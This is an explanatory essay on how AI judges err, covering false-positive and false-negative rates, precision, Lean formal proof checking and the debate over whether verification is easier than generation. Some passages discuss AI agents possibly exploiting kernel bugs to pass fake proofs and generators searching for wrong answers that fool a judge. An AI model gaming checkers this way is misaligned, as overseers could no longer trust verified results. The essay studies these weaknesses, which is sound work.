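# Verifier error rates, problem difficulty and repeated sampling

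## Two kinds of judging error and how they are measured

An AI judge, also called a verifier, reads a proposed solution to a problem, called a candidate, and accepts it as correct or rejects it. The model that wrote the candidate is the generator. The judge is often a large language model, though a program or a person can do the same job. Judges matter most when nobody has an answer key. Developers use them to pick good answers out of many attempts, to decide which attempts earn a reward during training, and to spare human experts from reading incorrect ones.

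Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 99 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3, 19 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. One candidate solution reaches 46 this way, while another does not subtract the overlap and gives 52. A judge makes a false positive error if it accepts 52 and a false negative error if it rejects 46.

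*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examined flawed proofs that language-model judges had accepted. In some cases the judge repeated the bad step and approved it. In others it supplied the missing argument itself and never marked the gap as an error. False negatives often have a different cause. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the candidate's. A judge that forgets the overlap will therefore reject the correct answer, 46, and also accept the wrong answer, 52.

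| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate is correct | true positive | false negative |
| Candidate is wrong | false positive | true negative |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong candidates that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct candidates that it rejects. The true-negative rate (TNR = 1 − FPR) is the share of wrong candidates that it rejects, and the true-positive rate (TPR = 1 − FNR) is the share of correct candidates that it accepts. The FPR depends only on wrong candidates and the FNR only on correct ones, so neither can be calculated from the other. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one language-model judge had an FPR of 33.6% and an FNR of 16.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It also reports that the scoring model AceMath-7B-RM, on a different test, had an FPR of only 2.0%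 but an FNR of 39.2%.

To measure the rates, researchers collect candidates that someone has already marked correct or wrong, hide the marks from the judge, and count how often its verdicts differ from them. Errors in the marks therefore make the measured rates less accurate. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined proofs marked correct that strict judges had rejected. In most of these apparent false negatives, GPT-5 mini and stronger models had found a real and critical error that the human annotators had missed. Many smaller models, however, did reject correct proofs.

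Papers also differ in what they call a "positive". Here it always means "accepted as correct", but some papers treat the judge as a fault detector, so a positive is a candidate with an error in it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that if the task is debugging, accepting a wrong proof is a false negative because the judge has failed to detect an error. Naik and colleagues also use the words this way, as does *FaithSieve* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4 on 153 correct and 197 incorrect olympiad proofs. Asked directly, the model flagged 33 of the correct proofs and accepted 8 of the incorrect ones. The paper lists these as a false-positive rate of 21.57% and a false-negative rate of 4.06%. In the terms used here, the false-negative rate is 21.57% and the false-positive rate is 4.06%, so copying the paper's labels unchanged would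 make a rather strict judge look lenient.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. If 20 of 1,000 candidates are correct, a judge that rejects every candidate without reading it is right 980 times, so its accuracy is 98%. Yet the judge is useless, because it rejects every correct solution. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) object to accuracy for this reason in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, since valid solutions are rare in hard research problems.

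Some judges reject every solution they are given. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to write checking programs for 222 tasks, then ran the programs on 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions. In the records they analysed, programs that rejected every solution to their task produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of all false rejections. Rejecting every solution in that pool would give an accuracy of 69%.

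The usual repair is balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates. A judge that always gives the same verdict gets 50%, whatever the mix of candidates. Yin and colleagues rescale this so that a constant verdict scores 0 and perfect judging scores 100:

score = TPR + TNR − 100 (with both rates in percent)

This catches the lazy judge, but it still adds the two kinds of error together. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6-sol scored almost the same on VerifierBench, 53.4 and 52.9, but made different errors. Kimi K3's programs accepted 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 83.2% of invalid ones, while GPT-5.6-sol's accepted 56.8% and rejected 96.0%. Kimi K3 would be better for someone who must not lose a rare correct solution, and GPT-5.6-sol for someone whose system acts on whatever passes.

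### Precision

Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. It measures how likely an accepted candidate is to be correct, which the error rates alone do not. It depends on both the judge and the set of candidates the judge was given.

Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, often called the base rate. Out of N candidates, pN are correct, and the judge accepts p × TPR × N of them. The other (1 − p)N are wrong, and the judge accepts (1 − p) × FPR × N of those. Precision is the correct acceptances divided by all acceptances, and N cancels:

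precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Suppose a judge has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. If half of 1,000 candidates are correct, it accepts 450 correct candidates and 50 wrong ones, so its precision is 90%. If only 2% of the 1,000 are correct, then with the same error rates it accepts 18 of the 20 correct candidates and 98 of the 980 wrong ones. Its precision is then 18 out of 116, or about 16%.

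False positives cause nearly all of the drop in precision. If the judge accepted all 20 correct candidates in the second pile instead of 18, precision would rise only to 17%. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.2% to bring precision back to 90% at the same true-positive rate.

Nie and colleagues measure reviewing workload by how many accepted candidates an expert must read for each valid solution, which is one divided by precision. In the 2% pile, an expert reads 116 candidates to find 18 good ones, or between six and seven for each. Precision also limits how much a generator can gain from a judge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) shows that with unlimited sampling, a system that keeps generating new solutions until the judge accepts one has an expected correctness that approaches the judge's precision. The gain is then precision minus the generator's accuracy,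 which is 40 percentage points in the half-correct pile and between 13 and 14 in the 2% pile.

This also matters outside mathematics, for example in citation checking. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models spot made-up references, treating a made-up reference as the positive class. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the valid entries. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 47.6% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 5.0% of the valid entries. If 2% of references were fake, those rates would give a precision of about 11% for Claude and 16% for Gemini, so most flags from either model would be false alarms.

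Google DeepMind encountered a low base rate in December 2025, when it ran its mathematics agent Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a public database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's built-in verifier helped narrow these to 212 possible solutions. Human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them. They found 63 technically correct, a precision of 31.5%, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask, a precision of 6.5%. Neither of the verifier's error rates can be calculated from these figures, because that would also require grading the solutions it rejected.

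### Problem difficulty

Problem difficulty needs a definition that doesn't depend on the judge, or any claim about judges and hard problems will be circular. Zhou and colleagues use the pass rate. They had 15 models attempt each problem 64 times, calculated each model's share of correct attempts, and averaged the 15 shares. A lower average means a harder problem.

This score measures solving and doesn't directly measure checking. It is also fairly coarse, since a problem that three of the 15 models always solve and the other twelve never solve gets the same score, 0.2, as a problem that every model solves one time in five. The score also depends on which models were chosen, so a problem that these 15 failed to solve may be easy for newer ones.

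When a generator attempts a problem, the expected share of correct candidates is its pass rate on that problem, p in the formula above. Harder problems therefore lower a judge's precision even if its error rates stay the same. Zhou and colleagues avoided this effect by giving each judge, where possible, four correct and four incorrect solutions per problem from each generator, and by reporting the two rates separately. This let them test whether the rates themselves change with difficulty, and they found that the two behaved differently.

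### Solving, confirming and finding the flaw

When people discuss whether "checking is easier than solving", they combine several different tasks. Solving means producing one correct solution by any route. Confirming means recognising that a correct solution is correct. Flaw-finding means locating the error in an incorrect solution. The pass rate measures solving, the true-positive rate measures confirming, and the true-negative rate measures flaw-finding, though only roughly.

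Confirming that a solution is correct can be hard, because a problem may have many correct solutions and the judge has to accept all of them. In one VerifierBench task, an agent had to handle a customer who wanted to close a credit card. GPT-6-astra wrote a checking program with a list of permitted operations, but left out a harmless query that looks up the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions in the test used that query, so the program rejected them all.

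Skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee skill at finding flaws either. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models 324 subtly wrong programs from coding contests and asked for an input on which each program would fail. o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, found a failing input for fewer than 9% of the programs, although its competition rating implied that it could solve about 48% of the problems from scratch. This task requires more than judging does, since a judge may correctly suspect that a program is wrong without being able to build an input that breaks it.

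The true-negative rate is only a rough measure because a judge can suspect that a proof is wrong without locating the error, and it gets credit for rejecting a wrong proof even if its reason is bad. Naik and colleagues saw this problem with one strict prompt, under which most models almost stopped accepting flawed proofs. They couldn't tell from the verdicts alone whether the models had found the errors or were rejecting nearly everything, and the same prompt also made models reject more correct proofs. Some tests now score the reason as well. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of answers that rely on outdated documents, counts a fault as caught only if the judge names the document and says that a newer one has replaced it. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives a rejection a lower grade if the judge misses the first fatal error. On the FaithSieve proofs, the most common failure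 left after the paper's improvements was that the judge correctly rejected a proof but pointed to the wrong place.

Flaw-finding has two parts, searching for a possible error and deciding whether it is real and serious. To separate them, Nie and colleagues had the model gpt-oss-120b judge research-level proofs, both as whole solutions and one specific proposed error at a time. They measured the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen bad item as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one, where random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on specific proposed errors.

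### Why the same judge can change its verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so one different token near the start can lead to a different argument and verdict.

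A model's output for the same prompt often varies even when the "temperature" is set to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to how servers group requests. Computers round the results of long sums, so the order of addition slightly changes the total, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. The company sent one prompt to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens. After the company rewrote the calculations so that the grouping no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical.

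How often verdicts change depends on the judge and on the item. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that question, but roughly three questions in ten never produced a dissenting verdict, while a few split almost evenly. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and Yagubyan shuffled their order between calls, so some of the changes may come from a preference for whichever answer appears first. Newer judges seem more consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a test set for judges, and found that individual runs matched the model's own majority verdict on 92% to 99% of items. A consistent judge can still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B matched its own majority verdict 98.7% of the time but changed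 its verdict on 36.7% of items when the two answers swapped places. Verdicts on proofs can vary more. Naik and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-35B for three verdicts on each proof in one collection, and all three agreed on only 76.8% of the proofs.

A judge's acceptance propensity for a candidate, written q, is the probability that one fresh call to the judge accepts that candidate. The false-positive rate for single calls is the average of q over wrong candidates, and the false-negative rate is the average of 1 − q over correct ones. Judges with the same average can behave very differently. If one judge has q = 0.1 on every wrong candidate, and another has q = 1 on a tenth of them and q = 0 on the rest, both have a false-positive rate of 10%. Asking again and taking a vote can expose the first judge's mistakes, since most further calls will reject the candidate, but the second judge will accept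 the same wrong candidates every time.

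## The case that checking is easier than solving

The view that checking is easier than solving starts from problems like factoring, where a short program can check an answer and give the same verdict every time. To find a factor of 8,051, a solver can divide it by each prime number in turn, and the first one that works is 83, on the 23rd try. Checking the answer 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. The gap widens as numbers grow, because trying every prime is hopeless for a number with hundreds of digits, while a computer multiplies numbers of that size almost instantly.

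### Short certificates

Sudoku is similar. Solving a puzzle can take an hour of trial and error, but to check a filled grid one only has to confirm that it keeps the printed digits and that each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. In the satisfiability problem, the solver starts from a logical formula such as

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

and looks for a way to make each variable true or false so that the whole formula is true. Setting x and z to true and y to false works here, and one pass through the formula confirms it. Three variables allow only eight combinations, but 100 variables allow more than 10^30.

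The factors, the filled grid and the list of true and false values are certificates, meaning extra information that lets someone confirm an answer quickly. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, puts such problems in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if it has a checking procedure V such that, for every case x,

the answer for x is "yes" exactly when some certificate w makes V(x, w) accept

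The length of the certificate w and the running time of the verifier V must both stay below a fixed polynomial in the length of the input x, such as its square or cube. If the true answer is "no", V rejects every w. A language-model judge offers no such guarantee, since it may accept a persuasive wrong argument.

The definition of NP doesn't include a method for finding a certificate. It also doesn't imply that finding one is hard, because NP contains easy problems too, such as checking whether a list of numbers is in order. Most complexity theorists believe that some NP problems have no fast solving method, but that is a separate conjecture, P ≠ NP.

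The guarantee also covers only "yes" answers. If no combination of values makes a formula true, there is no list of values to check, and no one knows of a type of short certificate that would prove this for every such formula. In factoring, the same certificate can prove both "yes" and "no" answers. The full list of prime factors of 8,051, which is 83 and 97, proves both that the number has a factor below 90 and that it has none below 80 except 1.

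Finally, an answer alone often doesn't show that it is correct. Someone who reads that 46 whole numbers from 1 to 99 are divisible by 3 or 5 can't confirm it without counting them or following an argument.

### Wei's "asymmetry of verification"

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei applies the same idea to everyday work. He notes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but any user can quickly tell whether the site works. Answering some questions requires reading hundreds of web pages, but a direct search can quickly confirm a proposed answer. The Instagram example holds only for what users can see, since they won't notice if the site leaks passwords.

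Wei argues that AI becomes easier to train on a task the more of these properties the task has:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking one solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely
- the check can rank solutions by quality, as well as pass or fail them

Jason Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He argues that fast, accurate verdicts let a developer make many informative training updates. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses and checks. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1, because a program can measure every attempt.

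As further evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about tasks that are hard to check.

People can also make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. With an answer key, grading a competition answer is trivial, and good test cases save a programmer from reading the code. A judge without a reference answer lacks this help, so this part of the argument applies to it only if someone builds the key or the tests first. A task must also meet Wei's fourth property, accurate verdicts, which fast checking doesn't guarantee. Wei also gives examples where checking takes as long as solving, or longer, such as adding two 900-digit numbers or fact-checking an essay.

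### Formal proof checkers

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and leave out steps that they consider obvious, so a simple program can't check them. A formal proof includes every step. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The most popular software for this among mathematicians is Lean, in which a small program called the kernel must approve every proof.

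Suppose a proof has established that n is divisible by 6, and that if n is divisible by 6 then n is divisible by 3. The next line concludes that n is divisible by 3. The kernel checks that the first fact matches the condition in the "if" statement and accepts the line. It would reject a line that concluded from the same two facts that n is divisible by 4. The kernel applies the same rules to a homework exercise and to a famous conjecture. A hard theorem may need far more steps, and some may involve long calculations, but the check does not depend on how many years people spent looking for the proof.

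The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge called the argument "incredibly long at the moment". The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

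Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo. They covered five theorems, including the generalized hypothesis for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions. All 175,187 files compiled in Lean without errors. A Lean file can assume any statement as an extra axiom, including the one it is supposed to prove, but these theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel then rechecked and accepted every file, and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted everything the five theorems rely on.

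These checks were quick for a proof of this size. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. People have taken longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein's guide to it, which he wrote with help from AI models, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't fully prove. The first version of the proof was also longer than it needed to be. On November 25 Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same five theorems that was about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original's length, and six kernels accepted it.

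Formal checkers do make errors. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. It was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. The faulty kernel would have accepted the disproof on every call, so the disproof's acceptance propensity was 1 and repeating the check could not have helped.

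Experts disagree about how much a second checker helps. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026) writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), defends using a second checker even though a false proof passed both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda. He argues that the proof needed an unrelated bug in each program, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. Users therefore need current versions of both programs.

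Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with proofs of their reliability. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura explains that everything one of these checkers, con-leche, accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's code but not faults in the compiler, so the developers also made a version in Rust, where the same fault is unlikely. The Lean and Mathlib communities used both versions on the Riemann proof.

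Difficulty could still matter indirectly. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who created con-leche, mentions a worry that AI agents might look for a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof. Agents would then submit more fake proofs for harder theorems, and the false-positive rate might rise with difficulty even with the same checker. Breitner has seen no agent attempt this unless someone asked it to.

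False negatives are more ordinary. One checker, lean4lean, at first failed to approve five of the 175,187 files in the Riemann proof because their calculations hit its default step limit. All five passed when Sutherland raised the limit. Lean also rejects any proof with a gap, including a sound one whose author skipped a routine step, so a rejection doesn't show that the theorem is false or that the idea behind the proof is wrong.

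Writing the formal proof used to be the larger obstacle. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. As writing formal proofs takes less work, formal checking becomes practical for many more results.

### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

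Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one the author meant. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk" and leave that check to humans.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates the risk with Fermat's Last Theorem. A plausible two-line version in Lean states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the condition on n were "at least 3 and less than 3", no number would satisfy it, and Lean would accept a short and worthless proof.

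The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement is short. In Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, it takes two lines:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function. Experts had carefully checked its definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement in a journal more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities also put the statement in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

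Other statements need much more reading. Xena reports that a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on that list. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

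Sometimes the theorem proved in Lean is not the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and this is true of about 38 of them. One of those papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that Lean checked the main result, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it had.

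Formal checking therefore still requires some human judgement, but usually less. For the classification, a person needs to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, while the file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of code. The difficulty of that reading depends on the concepts in the statement, and even a theorem with a very hard proof can have a very simple statement.

### Do models check olympiad proofs better than they write them?

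Language-model judges mostly read ordinary prose, so the success of formal checkers doesn't automatically carry over to them. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the claim more directly. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 problems from recent mathematics competitions and kept 200 solutions, each divided into steps. Human experts labelled all 1,860 steps, using the official solutions as a reference, and three rounds of review followed. The work took more than 500 hours. The experts marked a step wrong if it contained an error, lacked a needed justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. They judged 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong.

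Each of the three models then judged the steps of its own solutions. For each solution, the researchers calculated a "solve rate", the share of steps that the experts had marked correct, and a "verification rate", the share of steps on which the model's verdict matched the experts' verdict. The verification rate was higher than the solve rate on all but a few problems. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a judge may not need to be as capable as the best generators.

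The comparison is weaker than it looks. A judge that accepts every step without reading it agrees with the experts on exactly the steps they marked correct, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. Treat each step as a candidate and let p be the share of steps that are correct, which is the solve rate. Then

verification rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR

and subtracting p gives

verification rate − solve rate = (1 − p) × TNR − p × FNR

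The first term on the right is the share of all steps that the judge correctly rejects, and the second is the share it wrongly rejects. A model's verification rate therefore exceeds its solve rate whenever more than half of the steps it rejects are wrong, even if it rejects very few.

Pandit and colleagues also had many models judge the steps from all three generators. The last column below is calculated from the rates they report and the numbers of correct and wrong steps.

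| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every step | 100% | 0% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 87.8% |

Llama 3.3 70B missed about nine out of ten wrong steps but still agreed with the experts more often than a judge that accepts every step would. GPT-5's result is much stronger, but a comparison with the solve rate alone would put both models in the same category.

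The rule about earlier errors also affects both rates. Suppose a ten-step proof goes wrong at step 4 and every later step depends on it. Only the first three steps count as correct, so the solve rate is 30%. A judge that finds the error can reject the remaining steps without examining them and reach a verification rate of 100%, while a judge that misses it and accepts every step scores 30%. Finding one error can therefore count as seven correct verdicts.

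Results for whole solutions support the view better. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72, or 5.6%. When it judged all 200 solutions, it accepted 97.6% of the correct ones and rejected 58.9% of the flawed ones. That is a score of 56.5 out of 100 on VerifierBench's scale, where giving every solution the same verdict scores 0. Claude could therefore often recognise a flawed proof on problems where it rarely wrote a fully correct one. Locating the error was harder. GPT-5 rejected 93.7% of the flawed solutions but correctly named the first wrong step in only 62.7% of them when the researchers asked for it directly. Claude's score is also partly due to the inclusion of its own solutions, whose mistakes were the easiest for all three models to catch. It was much worse at finding errors in the solutions of the two stronger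 models.

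## The case that checking can be as hard as solving, or harder

Reversing the factoring example makes checking harder than solving. Suppose the task is to give a number that is the product of exactly two primes. A solver can pick 83 and 97, multiply them and answer 8,051. A judge who sees only 8,051 has to factor it, and for primes a thousand digits long, no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer do that in a reasonable time.

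This example comes from a comment on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth argues that people believe checking is easier than solving because they think of problems in NP, which are easy to check by definition. He accepts that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check, but calls this a much less impressive claim.

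### One sure answer against any candidate

When a problem has several correct answers, a solver can choose one that is obviously correct, but a judge has to assess whichever answer it is given.

Suppose the task is to write a program that takes a positive whole number n and returns 2n. One line is enough: return n + n. But someone might submit this program instead:

1. Set m equal to n.
2. Until m equals 1, keep replacing it: with m/2 if m is even, with 3m + 1 if m is odd.
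3. Return n + n.

For n = 6, m goes through 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the program correctly returns 12. It returns the correct answer for every number anyone has tried. But if m never reaches 1 for some n, the program runs forever on that n and is wrong. The claim that m always reaches 1 is the Collatz conjecture, which is unproven. A judge would have to settle it to be sure whether the program is correct, even though the task is a beginner's exercise.

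Wentworth's own example is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no program can decide correctly for every program whether it halts. If a checker H could do this, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P halts when given its own text as input. D would then run forever if H outputs "halts", and stop if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's output is therefore wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

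The same limit applies to checking whether a program doubles numbers. Given any program P and input x, we can build a new program that takes a number n, runs P on x, and then returns 2n. The new program is correct exactly when P halts on x, so a perfect checker for doubling programs could also determine whether any program halts. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this limit to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or all lack.

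These theorems rule out a judge that always reaches a verdict and has both error rates at zero on every program, but they allow a false-positive rate of zero. As one commenter points out, a judge could accept only programs that contain no loops or recursive calls, since those always halt. It would never accept a program that runs forever, but it would reject many that halt. A solver who knows the rule can easily write a program that passes. The limit matters more when every useful solution is complicated, because such a judge would reject them all.

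### How many answers are correct

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains when solving is easier than checking. It compares an ideal solver, which always gives a correct answer, with an ideal judge, which always gives the right verdict.

If a question has only one correct answer, an ideal solver can also judge a candidate answer by solving the question and comparing the two answers. Checking is then no harder than solving, apart from the comparison. Using an ideal judge as a solver takes far more work, because it has to check one candidate after another until it accepts one, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the length of the question.

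When a problem has several correct answers, comparing the solver's answer with the candidate no longer works, since the two can differ and both be right. Having more correct answers also makes solving easier. If a share f of all possible answers is correct, someone who draws answers at random and shows each to the ideal judge needs 1/f draws on average, or four if a quarter are correct. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a larger board is easier to hit but its exact edge can still be hard to locate. Having many correct answers doesn't by itself make checking hard. For example, half of all whole numbers are odd, and the last digit shows whether a number is odd.

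Their main example uses graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. The task is to produce two graphs that are not isomorphic. A solver can draw one with three lines and another with four, but a judge may get a harder pair. For example, a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, with two lines at every dot, so the judge can't distinguish them by counting. The judge can notice that only the second graph is in two pieces, but larger pairs can match on that as well. Two graphs with 20 dots each have more than 10^18 possible relabellings, although good algorithms avoid trying them all.

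Nobody has proved that checking an arbitrary pair is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, and most complexity theorists doubt it. Chandak and colleagues are wrong to state it as fact. In 2015 László Babai announced an algorithm for this problem that is much faster than any known method for an NP-hard problem in the worst case. The example still shows that solving can be trivial when checking an arbitrary candidate takes real work.

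### Is a chance of catching the flaw enough?

Many replies to Wentworth's post accept the halting example but question its relevance. One commenter replaces it with the task of making a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. A worker can make a 12-inch pile and be sure it qualifies. A judge who receives a 6.0000001-inch pile needs very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall". But a customer can avoid the borderline case by asking for a taller pile.

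Another commenter suggests splitting the dispute into two claims. The first is that doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one, and the second is that finding a noteworthy example is harder than confirming it after someone points it out. The commenter thinks both are likely true, and they don't conflict. The halting example supports the first claim, and much everyday experience supports the second.

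It is very hard to establish that a large program has no security vulnerability, because a single weak spot anywhere in it is enough for an attacker. But anyone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by breaking in. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike writes that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large codebase, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can decide much more easily whether it is real. This fits the result from Nie and colleagues, whose judge did much better on specific proposed errors than on whole solutions.

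In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood published a map on which Kempe's method failed, which made the error easy to confirm.

Once someone has pointed out a flaw in a candidate solution, that flaw is proof that the candidate should be rejected, but there is often no comparable proof that a candidate should be accepted. A commenter objects that people could keep fixing the problems an AI reports and still have no reason to believe it when it reports that none are left.

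How much this matters depends on the judge's purpose. The commenter with the sand pile notes that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. A reply argues that this holds only because nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error carried a death sentence. The first commenter answers that nobody would feel competent to write one either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability of being caught".

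That is a reasonable standard when the same party cheats repeatedly and getting caught once ends the arrangement. If each fraud has a 10% chance of discovery, someone who commits 20 has an 88% chance of getting caught at least once, assuming the chances are independent. It is a poor standard when a single missed flaw is enough to cause harm. If 50 of 1,000 pieces of code contain a security hole and a reviewer catches 60% of them, 20 holes remain, and an attacker needs only one of them to get in.

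Sending doubtful work back also gives the generator more chances to get a wrong candidate accepted. Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of accepting each wrong candidate, again independently, and the generator keeps submitting new wrong ones. After 20 submissions, the chance that the judge has accepted at least one is 64%. A generator that is trying to deceive the judge can raise that chance by searching for candidates that look right. The same problem appears in the reply about reviewers, where an adversary looks for cases that will fool the person deciding what to send back.

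The commenters also disagree about whether some flaws stay hard to recognise after someone has pointed them out. The commenter who defends delegation had looked at entries from a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once told where it was. The objection is that people would mostly fail to notice the cases that fooled them, so not having seen any is weak evidence. This objection is more serious for research plans and philosophical arguments, because they have no test like running the attack, which can show whether a software flaw is real.

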